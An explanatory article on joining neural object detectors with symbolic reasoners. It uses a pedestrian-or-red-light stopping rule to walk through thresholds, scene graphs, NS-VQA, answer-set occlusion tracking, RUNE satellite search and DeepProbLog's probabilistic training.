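# Combining Symbolic Relational Reasoning with Neural Visual Detectors

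## What is the problem of joining logic to a vision network?

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with symbolic methods, which draw conclusions from explicit facts and rules. In computer vision, it seems natural to have a network find the objects in an image and a logical component work out what follows from their presence. Systems that do both are called hybrids, and researchers have built them to answer questions about pictures, label road scenes and decide when a car should stop.

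Suppose a car's dashcam takes a picture of a street, and the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.49 and "red light" a score of 0.45. Most drivers would brake on two separate hints, each close to even odds. Whether the car stops depends on how its builders connected the network to the rule, and with one common connection it drives on. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this example to introduce the subject.

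### What the network hands over

An object detector is a network that finds objects or properties in an image and gives each a score between 0 and 1. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes the output of most detectors as a large, fixed number of candidate boxes, each with the coordinates of two opposite corners, a probability for every label on a list, and a confidence score. A step called non-maximum suppression then removes duplicate boxes, after which the system ignores every box that scores below a threshold the user picks.

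A confidence score of 0.49 often doesn't mean there is a 49% chance that the object is a pedestrian. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues, who showed that the confidence of modern networks often fails to match their accuracy, and by Kuzucu and colleagues, who noted that common evaluations just fix the threshold at a value such as 0.3 or 0.5. In the street scene, a threshold of 0.3 keeps both objects, but a threshold of 0.5 removes them, and later components then have no record of either.

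A detection threshold that works in one set of conditions can also fail in another. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) took a detector with frozen weights and aimed to miss at most 20% of the objects in an image. On BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, a threshold fitted to clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds met the 20% target but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. So a reasoner working from this detector at night either gets no facts about roughly a third of the objects or gets dozens of facts about objects that do not exist. The misses are the worse problem, because they leave no trace while the system is running.

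### What a reasoner needs

Logic operates on statements rather than boxes, so someone has to decide which statements to use. A concept, such as "pedestrian" or "red_light", is a named property that the network detects in the image and that the rules refer to. Applying a concept to a particular object gives a fact, such as pedestrian(a). A relation is a statement about two or more objects, such as left_of(a, b). A rule is a logical formula over concepts, relations and decisions.

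Some relations are easy to compute. A program can determine left_of(a, b) by comparing the horizontal coordinates of two boxes. Relations like "riding" and "holding" are harder and need a learned classifier. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Visual Reasoning with Scene Graphs*, by Khan, Ilievski and colleagues, describes the usual method. A detector finds objects such as a woman, a racket and a tennis court, and a second network labels each pair with a relation such as "holding", "in front of" or "on". The result is a scene graph, with objects as nodes and relations as links between them. The labels are often too vague to be useful. Generic words like "on" and "has" dominate Visual Genome, a crowd-annotated image collection on which many of these systems train. If the graph contains only "man on bike" instead of "man riding bike", a program can't apply a rule about giving cyclists extra room.

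Then there is the rule itself. Marconato and colleagues write the street rule as an equivalence:

pedestrian ∨ red_light ⇔ ¬go

The symbol ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and the double arrow means that each side implies the other. Read from left to right, the rule says that if there is a pedestrian or a red light, the car may not go. Read from right to left, it says that if there is no pedestrian and no red light, the car may go. A missing fact can therefore affect the conclusion. If both candidates fall below a threshold of 0.5, the reasoner starts with no pedestrian and no red light, and validly deduces that the car may go. If the rule ran only from left to right, the reasoner would reach no conclusion in this case, and some other part of the system would have to decide.

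### What each half lacks alone

A network trained on enough examples of stopping and going, with no logic added, may well behave as the rule requires nearly all the time. But behaving in accordance with a rule is different from following it, a distinction the psychologist Stevan Harnad took from Wittgenstein. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gives the example of a thermostat, which can be described as obeying the rule "if the temperature falls below 70 degrees, turn on the furnace", even though that rule is written nowhere inside it. Likewise, nobody can open up the network, find the stopping rule, and change it or check that it always applies.

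In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) measured how often video networks break logical rules. They took 22 driving videos in which every box has labels from a list of 41, covering who is there, what they are doing and where. They then wrote 243 rules that all the correct labels satisfy, typically simple ones such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. They trained six networks on the labels alone. At every threshold they tried, more than 90% of each network's predictions broke at least one rule. More accurate networks did not reliably follow the rules better.

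At strict thresholds, many of the violations behind that figure are probably omissions, not contradictions such as a light that is both red and green. Most of the 243 rules forbid two labels from occurring together, but two require certain labels to be present, for instance that every box have some agent in it. A box to which the network assigns no labels breaks exactly those two. The six networks also date from 2022, and large models now reason over images directly. Still, nothing in the training of these six made the rules binding, and a reader would not have guessed from the accuracy scores how often the networks broke them. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) consider today's much stronger networks and still see room for an explicit symbolic part where somebody wants a smaller model, an enforceable constraint, a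 certificate or a meaningful explanation.

Logic has the opposite defect. A reasoner can derive "stop" from "pedestrian", but it handles "pedestrian" only as a string of letters, and every derivation would still work if "xqz" replaced the word throughout the rules. This is the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad illustrates with someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though they could draw on their knowledge of the world as a codebreaker does. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn a first language this way, and a purely symbolic program is in the position of the first-language learner.

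He proposed a hybrid in which learned feature detectors would connect the elementary names to the things they refer to, and logic would build the rest. He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for the detectors. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, then "zebra = horse & stripes" doesn't need its own, and somebody who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the formula. Builders of vision hybrids hope for roughly the same thing.

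Harnad would not have liked most of the systems that came later, though, because they attach a detector to a logic solver. He rejected connecting a self-contained symbolic module to a perceptual front end in this way. He thought the problem was, strictly, one for theories of mind, but expected that grounding might bring practical gains in robotics and machine vision. His worry still applies in practice, because naming one of a network's outputs red_light does not make it respond to red lights. If the network learns only from stop-or-go decisions, that output may come to fire for pedestrians as well, an error that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

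### A short history

The idea of joining logic to neural networks is as old as neural networks. Wang, Yang and Wu (2022), in *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI*, trace it to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts interpreted "and", "or" and "not" as simple threshold units in a network. From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many AI systems ran on handwritten symbols and rules, including programs that interpreted scenes. Harnad describes how those programs tended to fail. A program could answer questions about who did what and where, but an unexpected question would reveal that it did not represent the phone as still existing after somebody hung up and left the room. In the 1990s, Towell and colleagues compiled handwritten rules into a network and let training correct them. Such early hybrids could not learn from large, noisy data, and the success of deep learning in the 2010s pushed them aside.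 Interest returned as the weaknesses of deep networks became clear. Several designs that people still build on date from those years, including Logic Tensor Networks from 2016, and DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and the question-answering system NS-VQA from 2018.

### Three choices every design makes

Anyone building a hybrid has to decide where the network stops and the logic starts, and what information passes between them. If only yes-or-no facts pass, after a threshold of 0.5, the two objects scored 0.49 and 0.45 are both dropped, so the system treats the street as empty and the car goes. If the scores themselves pass, and they are the probabilities of two independent events, the chance that neither object is there is 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28, which leaves a 72% chance that the rule demands a stop. The image, the detector and the rule are the same in both cases. However, the scores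 may not be probabilities. As Marra and colleagues point out, confining an output to the range from 0 to 1 does not make it behave like one. The logic can also come much later in the system, with a network choosing the driving command and the rules only checking it before the car acts.

Builders also have to decide whether a rule is soft or hard. A soft constraint is a penalty during training that teaches the network to break the rule less, but the network can still break it on a new image. The output cannot violate a hard constraint, because some component blocks or repairs any output that would. Marra and colleagues rightly insist on this distinction, since people easily mistake a low violation rate in testing for a guarantee. But a hard rule guarantees only that the decision is consistent with the concepts, not that the concepts are true of the street. In the running example, the car that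 drives on with both scores under the threshold has still obeyed the hard rule.

Often people write the rules by hand and only the detector learns, though some systems learn rules too. The detector can learn from images in which people have marked every pedestrian and every red light, which takes a lot of work, or only from the final decision, which takes less work but gives much less information about the concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that most hybrids of the kind they study, in which a rule derives the answer from the concepts, learn only from the final decision. Training this way does not require the logic to be a smooth function of the sort that neural training normally works with. In one method, abductive learning, a program searches for the concepts closest to the network's current guess that would give the right answer, and then uses those as training labels. Suppose that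 in the street scene the right answer is "stop" and the network's best guess is that there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light. "Only a pedestrian" and "only a red light" each change one concept, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

### The main ways of joining the halves

The table sorts the common designs by these choices. Its last column refers to computer scientist Henry Kautz's six types of hybrid, numbered by how closely they integrate the neural and symbolic parts.

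| Way of joining | What crosses the line | The rule at run time | Example | Kautz's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the detector, then run a reasoner on its output | Facts, usually after a threshold | Applied strictly to those facts | NS-VQA | 3 |
| Let a logic program call the network | Probabilities of concepts | Applied strictly; answers that break the rule get probability zero | DeepProbLog | 2 |
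| Put the rule into the training penalty | A penalty, during training only | Absent | Semantic Loss | 4 or 5 |
| Check the finished output | Labels or a driving command | Blocks or repairs violations | The rule-corrected outputs of Giunchiglia and colleagues | 3 or 6 |

Kautz's types are useful only for separating systems that keep a reasoner at run time (2 and 3) from those where the rules are built into the network or its training (4 and 5). The other distinctions are less clear. Type 1 covers ordinary networks that take in and put out symbols, such as language models, and Wang and colleagues doubt that it counts as neurosymbolic. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the neural and symbolic parts of a Type 3 system as working in parallel, while *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, describes them as running one after the other.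 Kautz held that no existing system had reached Type 6, full reasoning inside a network, but the survey assigns several working patterns to it. The survey describes its table matching designs to types as only indicative.

Mättas and colleagues, who cover work from 2020 to mid-2026, count a system as neurosymbolic only if it contains explicit symbolic structures with defined operations and those operations take a direct part in training or inference. Looking up documents, calling a tool or writing out a chain of reasoning in ordinary prose does not qualify. So a vision-language model, a large network that answers questions about images directly, is not a hybrid when it writes "there is a pedestrian, so the car should stop", however good the answer. If the same model outputs pedestrian(a) and a logic solver derives from it that the car should stop, the model is part of a hybrid system.

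## How does a separate reasoner use the output of a trained detector?

The simplest hybrid is a pipeline. Developers train the detector, freeze it, and then run a reasoner on its output, which the reasoner receives as a list of facts. Because the two parts are separate, a team can replace the detector without changing the rules, or add a rule without retraining the detector. After a wrong answer, they can read the facts to find out which part failed. However, if the detector misses something, the reasoner cannot check the image for it.

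### From boxes to relations

The pipeline starts by writing each detection down as a fact. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020), in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*, turn a bus in a street video into two lines:

```
det(det_1, bus, 99).
box2d(det_1, 8, 305, 992, 333).
```

The first line gives the label and a confidence of 99 out of 100. The second gives the box's left edge, top edge, width and height, all in pixels.

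Relations come next, and many of them need only arithmetic on these coordinates. Mezzi, Burghouts and Kruithof (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Inference on Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Text-to-Image Retrieval*, present RUNE, a system that searches satellite images. It compares the centres of two boxes:

left_of(a, b) is true if x(a) < x(b)

Here x is the horizontal coordinate of the centre, and y below is the vertical one. A distance relation compares the gap between the centres with a limit d that somebody has to choose:

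near(a, b) is true if √((x(a) − x(b))² + (y(a) − y(b))²) < d

RUNE has a yes-or-no relation of this kind in metres, and a graded one, is_close, whose score between 0 and 1 falls as the objects get further apart. Distances in metres are easy to calculate in overhead images because each pixel covers a known length of ground. If that length is half a metre, two boxes 60 pixels apart are 30 metres apart. This conversion fails for a dashcam, where a cyclist ten metres away and a lorry fifty metres away can have boxes that touch. A rule about keeping clear of cyclists therefore needs depth estimates as well as boxes.

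Even left_of has more than one reasonable definition. The bus above stretches from pixel 8 to pixel 1000, and in the same frame a car partly behind it has a predicted box from 904 to 1085. The bus is left of the car if we compare their centres. Suchan and colleagues compare edges instead, and by that definition the boxes overlap, so neither is left of the other. Whoever writes the rules has to know which definition the program uses.

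A bad definition can make a relation hold for almost any objects. In one of RUNE's examples, "three ships aligned" becomes three ships A, B and C with left_of(A, B) and left_of(B, C). Nearly any three ships satisfy this, even if they are scattered, because they can be labeled A, B and C from left to right.

The objects and relations together form a scene graph. Ten objects make 90 ordered pairs to check for each relation, so some systems store only the objects' positions and compute a relation when a query requires it. To answer a query, the system either runs a program, which is a fixed sequence of operations on the graph, or calls a solver, which searches for conclusions consistent with the facts and rules.

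### Answering questions about simple scenes

The program version has its best-known success on CLEVR (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a test with 100,000 computer-rendered images and about a million questions. Each image shows three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. To stop systems from guessing answers from the wording, Johnson and colleagues made the answers roughly equally common within each family of questions. They also defined spatial words by positions on the ground rather than in the picture, so one object is behind another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction.

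Every CLEVR question corresponds to a program. For "What colour is the cube left of the big sphere?", the program takes all the objects, keeps the large ones, keeps the spheres, checks that exactly one remains, collects everything to its left, keeps the cubes, checks again for exactly one, and returns its colour. Johnson and colleagues ran these programs on the true scene graphs to get the official answers.

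In *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (VQA stands for visual question answering), Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built a three-part pipeline for this test. The scene parser is a detector that outlines each object, labels its colour, material, size and shape, and drops any object whose box scores below 0.9. Another network estimates each remaining object's 3D position. The question parser is a network that translates the English question into a program. The program executor is a set of ordinary Python functions, one per operation, with no learned parts. If the operations don't fit together, for instance because one needs an object but receives a number, the system picks an answer at random.

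The scene parser learned from 4,000 rendered images with every object correctly labelled. The question parser learned first from a small number of questions paired with their correct programs, then from questions paired only with answers. In this second stage, the parser proposed a program, the executor ran it, and the parser received a reward if the answer was right.

The system answered 99.8% of the questions correctly after training with 270 annotated programs, three for each of the 90 question families. Its accuracy fell to 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90. People scored 92.6%. Several rivals trained on all 700,000 programs in the dataset scored slightly below 99.8%. MAC, a purely neural system, reached 98.9% without any programs, so the explicit reasoner improved accuracy by less than a percentage point. Its clearer advantages were that it needed fewer question-answer pairs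 than MAC and that anyone could read the program behind an answer. A rival that also generated programs tended to produce long, incorrect ones that happened to give the right answer.

The near-perfect score is weaker evidence of reasoning than it might seem. The executor performs the same operations that generated the official answers, so the answer is right whenever both parsers are right. The networks had to learn to translate images and questions into a language that already fitted the test. Johnson and colleagues had warned that a system hand-built around the CLEVR world might do well on it and still fail on real images.

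Further tests by Yi and colleagues support this. On questions that people wrote freely about the same kind of images, accuracy was 67.8% with 1,000 annotated programs and 67.0% with 18,000, so more annotation did not help. On Minecraft scenes the system reached 87.3%, and most of the wrong answers came from objects largely hidden behind others.

In the training images, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. When the test images swapped these colours, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, the worst result and lower than the 68.7–78.8% of four neural rivals. The scene parser had learned to identify shapes by colour, so the executor was reasoning correctly from wrong shape labels. Because the parts were separate, Yi and colleagues could find the fault and fix it. They gave the scene parser a shape network that worked on grey-scale images,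 and accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4% without any new questions or programs.

### Explaining why a road user has vanished

In video, unlike in single images, a road user can drop out of the detections and still be on the road. A reasoner that receives only the current frame's facts then has no record of that road user. Örebro University's *New AI method makes self-driving vehicles better drivers* gives the example of a cyclist who passes behind a car, and claims that for a self-driving vehicle "the cyclist ceases to exist". That is an exaggeration, since ordinary tracking software can carry a lost object forward for a few frames.

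Suchan and colleagues tackle this with answer set programming (ASP), a logic programming method in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions consistent with given facts and rules. Rader and Russo (2025), in *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, single out two features that suit it to commonsense reasoning. A statement counts as false unless there is evidence for it, and new evidence can cancel an old conclusion. Part of the street rule could look like this in ASP:

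```
go :- not pedestrian, not red_light.
```

This means "go if there is no evidence of a pedestrian and no evidence of a red light". If the detector reports a pedestrian, the solver withdraws "go". This suits traffic rules, which have many exceptions, but when the detector misses a pedestrian, the solver treats the missing evidence as grounds for "go".

The remedy in Suchan and colleagues' system is to demand an explanation whenever an object disappears. Logicians call this kind of inference, from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it, abduction. For each frame of video, the system works as follows:

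1. A detector finds the objects in the frame. For every object that the system is already following, called a track, a standard motion-prediction method (a Kalman filter) estimates where its box should be now. The system then measures how far each predicted box overlaps each detected one.
2. The solver has to choose exactly one option for each track. It can match the track to a detection, halt it, resume it, end it or ignore it. A match requires the same label, enough confidence and enough overlap. If the solver halts a track, it must also name an event that explains why. One such event is that the object hid behind another, which the rules allow only if the two boxes overlap and both objects were visible until then. Another is that the detector missed it.
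3. Among all the consistent combinations, the solver picks the one with the best total overlap, and after that the one that starts and ends the fewest tracks.

In frame 235 of one video, the detector finds a person, the bus and four traffic lights, but not a car that the system had been following. The car's predicted box overlaps the bus's detected box by only about 3%, and the rules forbid matching a car to a bus anyway. The solver therefore halts the car's track and infers that the bus is hiding the car. When a car comes into view in frame 268, the solver resumes the old track, treating this as the same car.

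The hypothesis can also support a prediction. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019), the first version of the work, describes a car that vanishes in frame 179 behind another car turning left. A rule extends the hidden car's motion in a straight line and predicts that it will reappear in frame 202. A second rule issues a warning if the predicted position is in front of the system's own vehicle, and a controller could use that warning to slow down.

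Suchan and colleagues tested this approach on recorded video, without controlling a vehicle. Their main measure was tracking accuracy, which starts from 100% and subtracts for missed objects, false boxes and mixed-up identities. On KITTI, a collection of driving videos, explaining disappearances raised accuracy from 45.7% to 50.5% for cars and from 28.7% to 32.6% for pedestrians. On crowd videos filmed from slightly above, where few people vanish completely, accuracy rose only 1.2 points. Most of the net gain for KITTI cars came from reducing identity mix-ups from 1,097 to 165. The system also missed fewer cars, but its false boxes rose from 785 to 1,311. These figures don't measure how often a road user whom the solver placed behind a bus was really there, or how accurate the predicted reappearances were.

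Speed depends heavily on how crowded the scene is. Suchan and colleagues timed the solver on artificial scenes with overlapping tracks, using a six-core desktop processor:

| Objects tracked | Solver time per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 ms | 43 |
| 10 | 31 ms | 32 |
| 20 | 62 ms | 16 |
| 50 | 512 ms | 2 |
| 100 | 3,996 ms | 0.25 |

The accompanying text gives a speed of 30 frames per second for 20 objects, but the measured speed is 16. On KITTI the solver ran at 33.9 frames per second and the detector at 45, so running them one after the other would process about 19 frames per second. That may be fast enough for a quiet road, but processing would be far too slow at a busy junction with 50 road users. Rader and Russo list timeouts and poor scaling among the main weaknesses of ASP-based hybrids in general.

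In a later, faster open release, *ASP-Driven Visual Commonsense*, Suchan, Bhatt and Monsen (2025) report over 200 frames per second for simple tracking alone, at 41.4% accuracy on a standard set of street videos. Adding the occlusion rules raises accuracy to 46.2% and lowers the speed, though they say it stays above real time. An extension that also uses a neural network to compare objects' appearance, and learns how to weight the evidence, reached 62.0% on part of the same collection. The test sets are not quite identical, but better perception and learned weights seem to have helped tracking considerably more than the occlusion rules did.

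The rules also have a gap that matters for driving. An object can only hide if the system was already following it, so a child who steps out from between two parked vans, and whom the detector never found before, gets no hypothesis at all. One answer is to borrow somebody else's view. Saz, Xu and Fekri (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication*, have cars send facts such as IsPedestrian(p1) and InIntersection(v1, p1), meaning that pedestrian p1 is in the intersection relevant to vehicle v1, to a roadside unit. The unit combines them and tells each car what follows. This helps with blind spots, but Saz and colleagues start from written descriptions of the scene and deliberately set detector errors aside. (ASP can also help choose a car's trajectory, a different job from interpreting what the camera shows.)

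### Passing on scores instead of facts

NS-VQA throws its detector's scores away once they have cleared the threshold. RUNE, the satellite-image search system, keeps them. A user types a query such as "two ships close to each other", and a large language model, GPT-4o, translates it into first-order logic, which can make statements about objects without naming particular ones:

ship(A) AND ship(B) AND is_close(A, B)

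A detector finds candidate objects, using a low threshold so that it misses few, and the reasoner tries them as A and B. The reasoner multiplies the scores of conditions joined by "and", and takes the highest score for "or" and when choosing among candidate objects.

Suppose someone searches for a plane to the left of another plane, and the detector outputs four planes with scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.70. The two highest-scoring candidates are in the right order, so their pair scores 0.90 × 0.85 × 1, or about 0.77. No other pair scores higher, so the image gets 0.77. If the scores are independent probabilities, this is too low, because it leaves out the other ways the query could be true. Any two real planes would satisfy the query, since one must be further left, and the chance that at least two of the four are real is about 97%. The exact answer requires adding up the probabilities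 of every situation that satisfies the formula. This is called weighted model counting and can take a lot of computation.

Even the method that needs less computation has to limit the combinations it checks. A query about ten objects in an image with 100 detections allows 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, ways to assign detections to objects. Mezzi and colleagues split the query into parts that share no objects and consider only detections with the right labels for each part. In their example, with a bridge left of a storage tank, three ships in a row and two harbours close together, this leaves 1,066 combinations.

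On the simplest queries, an average of 88% of RUNE's top results were relevant, against 64% for RemoteCLIP, a neural model that reduces the image and the query to one overall similarity score. The comparison somewhat favoured RUNE, because its detector had been trained on DOTA, the collection of labelled satellite images from which the test came, and none of the systems it was compared with was a current vision-language model. RUNE's reliance on a detector also made it more sensitive to images full of hard-to-detect objects, on which its performance dropped by 15%, compared with 8% for the best version of RemoteCLIP, which has no separate detector.

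### What a threshold loses

In the street scene, a threshold of 0.5 discards both the pedestrian at 0.49 and the red light at 0.45, so the car goes. If the scores are independent probabilities, there is a 72% chance that it should stop. The problem gets worse with more weak candidates. Under the same assumption, five possible pedestrians at 0.4 each make it 92% likely that at least one is real, and the threshold removes all five.

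Passing the scores on doesn't help if the reasoner combines them badly. RUNE takes the higher score for "or", so it would give the street scene 0.49, and a system that stops only above 0.5 would still drive on. Taking the higher score is correct only if the red light is never real without the pedestrian. Assuming the two are independent could also be wrong, since a single smear of reflected light might raise both scores. Depending on how the two events are connected, the true chance that at least one is real could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.94.

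Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would stop the car here, but it would also let in more false detections. Taylor and colleagues found that at night, a detector set to miss few objects can raise dozens of false alarms per image. The underlying problem is that a pipeline usually applies its threshold before any rules, and a single threshold for every object ignores how serious each mistake would be. Dropping a tree scored at 0.49 is safe for most driving decisions, but a sensible driver would brake for a pedestrian at a much lower score.

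### How errors add up

If a conclusion depends on ten detections, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For all ten to be right 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. RUNE's hardest queries involve ten objects, such as six planes in a row, three more planes in a row and an isolated roundabout. These compounded errors do less harm when RUNE ranks images for a single query, because multiplying so many scores lowers every image's total, but they would do a lot of harm to a system that had to answer yes or no.

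The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between results on CLEVR and on real roads. To get 99.8% of ten-object questions right, NS-VQA would need to be right about each object roughly 99.98% of the time, which is possible with clean rendered shapes. On KITTI, the detector behind Suchan and colleagues' best results found 69% of the cars. If its misses were independent, it would find all three cars in a group of three only about a third of the time.

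Real detection errors tend to occur together, because darkness or rain spoils many detections at once, so the chance of getting everything right is usually higher than the product of the individual probabilities. The form of the rule also matters. "Stop if there is a pedestrian" needs only one successful detection. If three people are crossing and the detector misses each of them 5% of the time, independently, it misses all three about once in 8,000 frames. But "go" requires that there be no pedestrian anywhere, so if one person is crossing alone, the detector's misses would make "go" wrong in one frame out of twenty. Tracking over time helps, because a road user detected a moment ago can stay on the list of facts through a missed frame.

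None of this changes the detector. It learned to find boxes in general, with no signal about which mistakes would change a conclusion. In a pipeline, it changes only when somebody traces a wrong answer back to it and retrains it, as Yi and colleagues did with their colour-blind shape network. Other hybrids train the detector through the reasoner, so that errors in the conclusions are used to correct it.

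## How can a detector learn from the answers of a logical rule?

Recordings of ordinary driving already show whether the driver stopped, so nobody has to add that label by hand. But a plain yes-or-no rule makes the label hard to learn from. Suppose the driver stopped, and the detector scored both of the rule's concepts at 0.3. Raising the scores to 0.4 would be an improvement, but with a threshold of 0.5 the rule would still output "go", so the training error would not change. Abductive learning gets around this by searching for concepts that would have given the right answer. The more common approach is to make the rule's output a number that varies smoothly with the scores, so that training can trace an error in the answer back to the detector.

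### Neural predicates and possible worlds

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, did this by extending ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. In ProbLog, a programmer writes `0.1::burglary` to state that a burglary has a probability of 0.1. DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply the number instead. A statement whose probability comes from a network is a neural predicate. The street rule needs two of them:

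```
nn(ped_net, [Image]) :: pedestrian(Image).
nn(red_net, [Image]) :: red_light(Image).
stop(Image) :- pedestrian(Image).
stop(Image) :- red_light(Image).
```

The first line runs a network called ped_net on the image and uses its output as the probability that pedestrian(Image) is true. The symbol `:-` means "if", and two rules with the same left-hand side together mean "or". As in ASP, a statement the program cannot derive counts as false, so if there is no pedestrian and no red light, "stop" is false and the car may go.

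The next step is to consider every combination of true and false facts, which ProbLog calls possible worlds. ProbLog treats the facts as independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its parts. With the scores of 0.49 and 0.45, there are four worlds:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.49 × 0.45 = 0.22 | Stop |
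| Yes | No | 0.49 × 0.55 = 0.27 | Stop |
| No | Yes | 0.51 × 0.45 = 0.23 | Stop |
| No | No | 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28 | Go |

The probability of "stop" is the sum over the three worlds in which it is true, or 0.72. In general, for a query q:

P(q) = Σ P(w), summed over all worlds w in which q is true

This is weighted model counting. A "model" here is a situation that makes a formula true, and the weights are the probabilities.

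### From the rule to a gradient

Listing the worlds works for two concepts but not for fifty, so DeepProbLog builds a shorter calculation. It first keeps only the parts of the program that are relevant to the query and turns them into a logical formula, here pedestrian ∨ red_light. It then compiles the formula into a form where replacing each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication gives the correct probability. Making these replacements produces an arithmetic circuit.

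The compiling is necessary because simply adding the scores gives 0.49 + 0.45 = 0.94, which counts the world with both a pedestrian and a red light twice. An equivalent formula avoids the overlap:

pedestrian ∨ (¬pedestrian ∧ red_light)

The two alternatives can't both be true, so adding them is correct: 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.45 = 0.72.

The same circuit gives the gradients, which measure how much the result would change if each input changed slightly. Write p for the pedestrian score and r for the red-light score. Then P(stop) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r), and:

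- P(stop) changes by 1 − r = 0.55 per unit of p
- P(stop) changes by 1 − p = 0.51 per unit of r

DeepProbLog computes these alongside the probabilities, by attaching a list of derivatives to every number in the circuit.

If the driver stopped, the training loss is −ln P(stop) = −ln 0.72 = 0.33. It would be zero if the system had been certain of "stop". Dividing the two derivatives of P(stop) by −0.72 gives the gradients of the loss, which are −0.76 for pedestrian and −0.71 for red_light. Ordinary backpropagation then computes how to change each weight inside the networks. The logic program doesn't need access to those weights because it passes back only one number for each network output.

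The gradients are negative, so raising either score lowers the loss. If training raised each score directly by a tenth of the size of its gradient, the scores would rise to about 0.57 and 0.52, and P(stop) to 0.79.

### What a "stop" label can and cannot settle

Training on the label raises both scores, whichever object is in the picture. If the picture shows an empty crossing with a red light, training still raises the pedestrian score, and slightly more than it raises the red-light score.

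"Go" labels are far more informative, because they mean that both concepts are absent. For the same scores, the loss for a "go" label is −ln 0.28 = 1.27, and the gradients are +1.96 and +1.82, so training pushes both scores down strongly. Over many images, the networks can learn that something present in the "stop" pictures is missing from the "go" pictures. But no label ever indicates that a picture contains a pedestrian and no red light. Marconato and colleagues point out that the rule treats the two concepts symmetrically, which is why the output named red_light can end up responding to pedestrians.

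If one concept scores higher early in training, its lead also tends to grow. With scores of 0.9 for pedestrian and 0.1 for red light, the gradients are −0.99 and −0.11, so training mostly raises the pedestrian score, which already explains the stop. That is reasonable if the 0.9 is right, but if it's wrong, a "stop" label does little to correct it.

Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate the method with a game that has the same structure. A player flips two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if either coin shows heads or the ball is red. In their example, the network predicts heads with probability 0.9 for the first coin and 0.2 for the second, and the chance of a red ball is 0.5. The chance of winning is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. Its derivative is 0.4 with respect to the first coin's probability of heads and 0.05 with respect to the second's.

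They tested a more complicated version with one coin and two urns, in which images of handwritten digits represented the coin (even for heads, odd for tails). From 256 games labelled only with their outcomes, the system learned to recognise heads and the colours of the balls, and it predicted all 64 test games correctly.

### How well this works on digits

The standard test for DeepProbLog is adding handwritten digits. The system gets two images, such as a 3 and a 5, and the label 8, but nobody tells it which digits the images show. The program contains the definition of addition, and the network has to learn to read. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer version of the first paper, Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary network that learned to go straight from two images to one of the 19 possible sums:

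| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| 3,000 | 92.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | 67.2% | 23.6% |

The ordinary network has to learn roughly 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits. DeepProbLog's advantage is therefore largest when there is little data, although with 300 pairs its accuracy varied a lot between runs (±25 points). Without further training, its digit reader also did about as well in a program for adding two-digit numbers as a system trained on that task.

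A detector can learn more from a sum than from a "stop" label. A sum of 0 means that both digits are 0, and a sum of 18 means that both are 9. Once the detector can recognize 0s and 9s, sums such as 1 and 17 help it learn 1s and 8s. In the street rule, only the "go" label is this unambiguous. The digit task also leaves out the detector's hardest job, finding an unknown number of objects, because each image contains exactly one digit and the total number of digits is always known.

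Drivers also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with pedestrians or red lights, and an experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues suggests a way to handle such cases. They replaced some of the sums with random numbers and added a line to the program stating that a label is random with some unknown probability. With 80% of the labels replaced, the system got 73.2% of the test sums right, against 8.8% for the ordinary network, and it estimated the share of random labels at 80.3%. The street program could include a similar line for "stopped for another reason".

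### Fuzzy logic as the cheaper alternative

Fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and calculates the degree of a compound statement directly from the degrees of its parts. This avoids counting possible worlds, so the amount of computation grows only with the length of the formula.

Logic Tensor Networks learn from logical rules by representing each concept or relation as a trainable function from an object's features to a degree of truth, then adjusting these functions to make the rules as true as possible. According to Manhaeve and colleagues, Donadello and colleagues applied this to image interpretation in 2017. Donadello's team wrote rules about the network's output in first-order logic, used fuzzy logic to measure how far the output violated them, and added that measure to the training loss.

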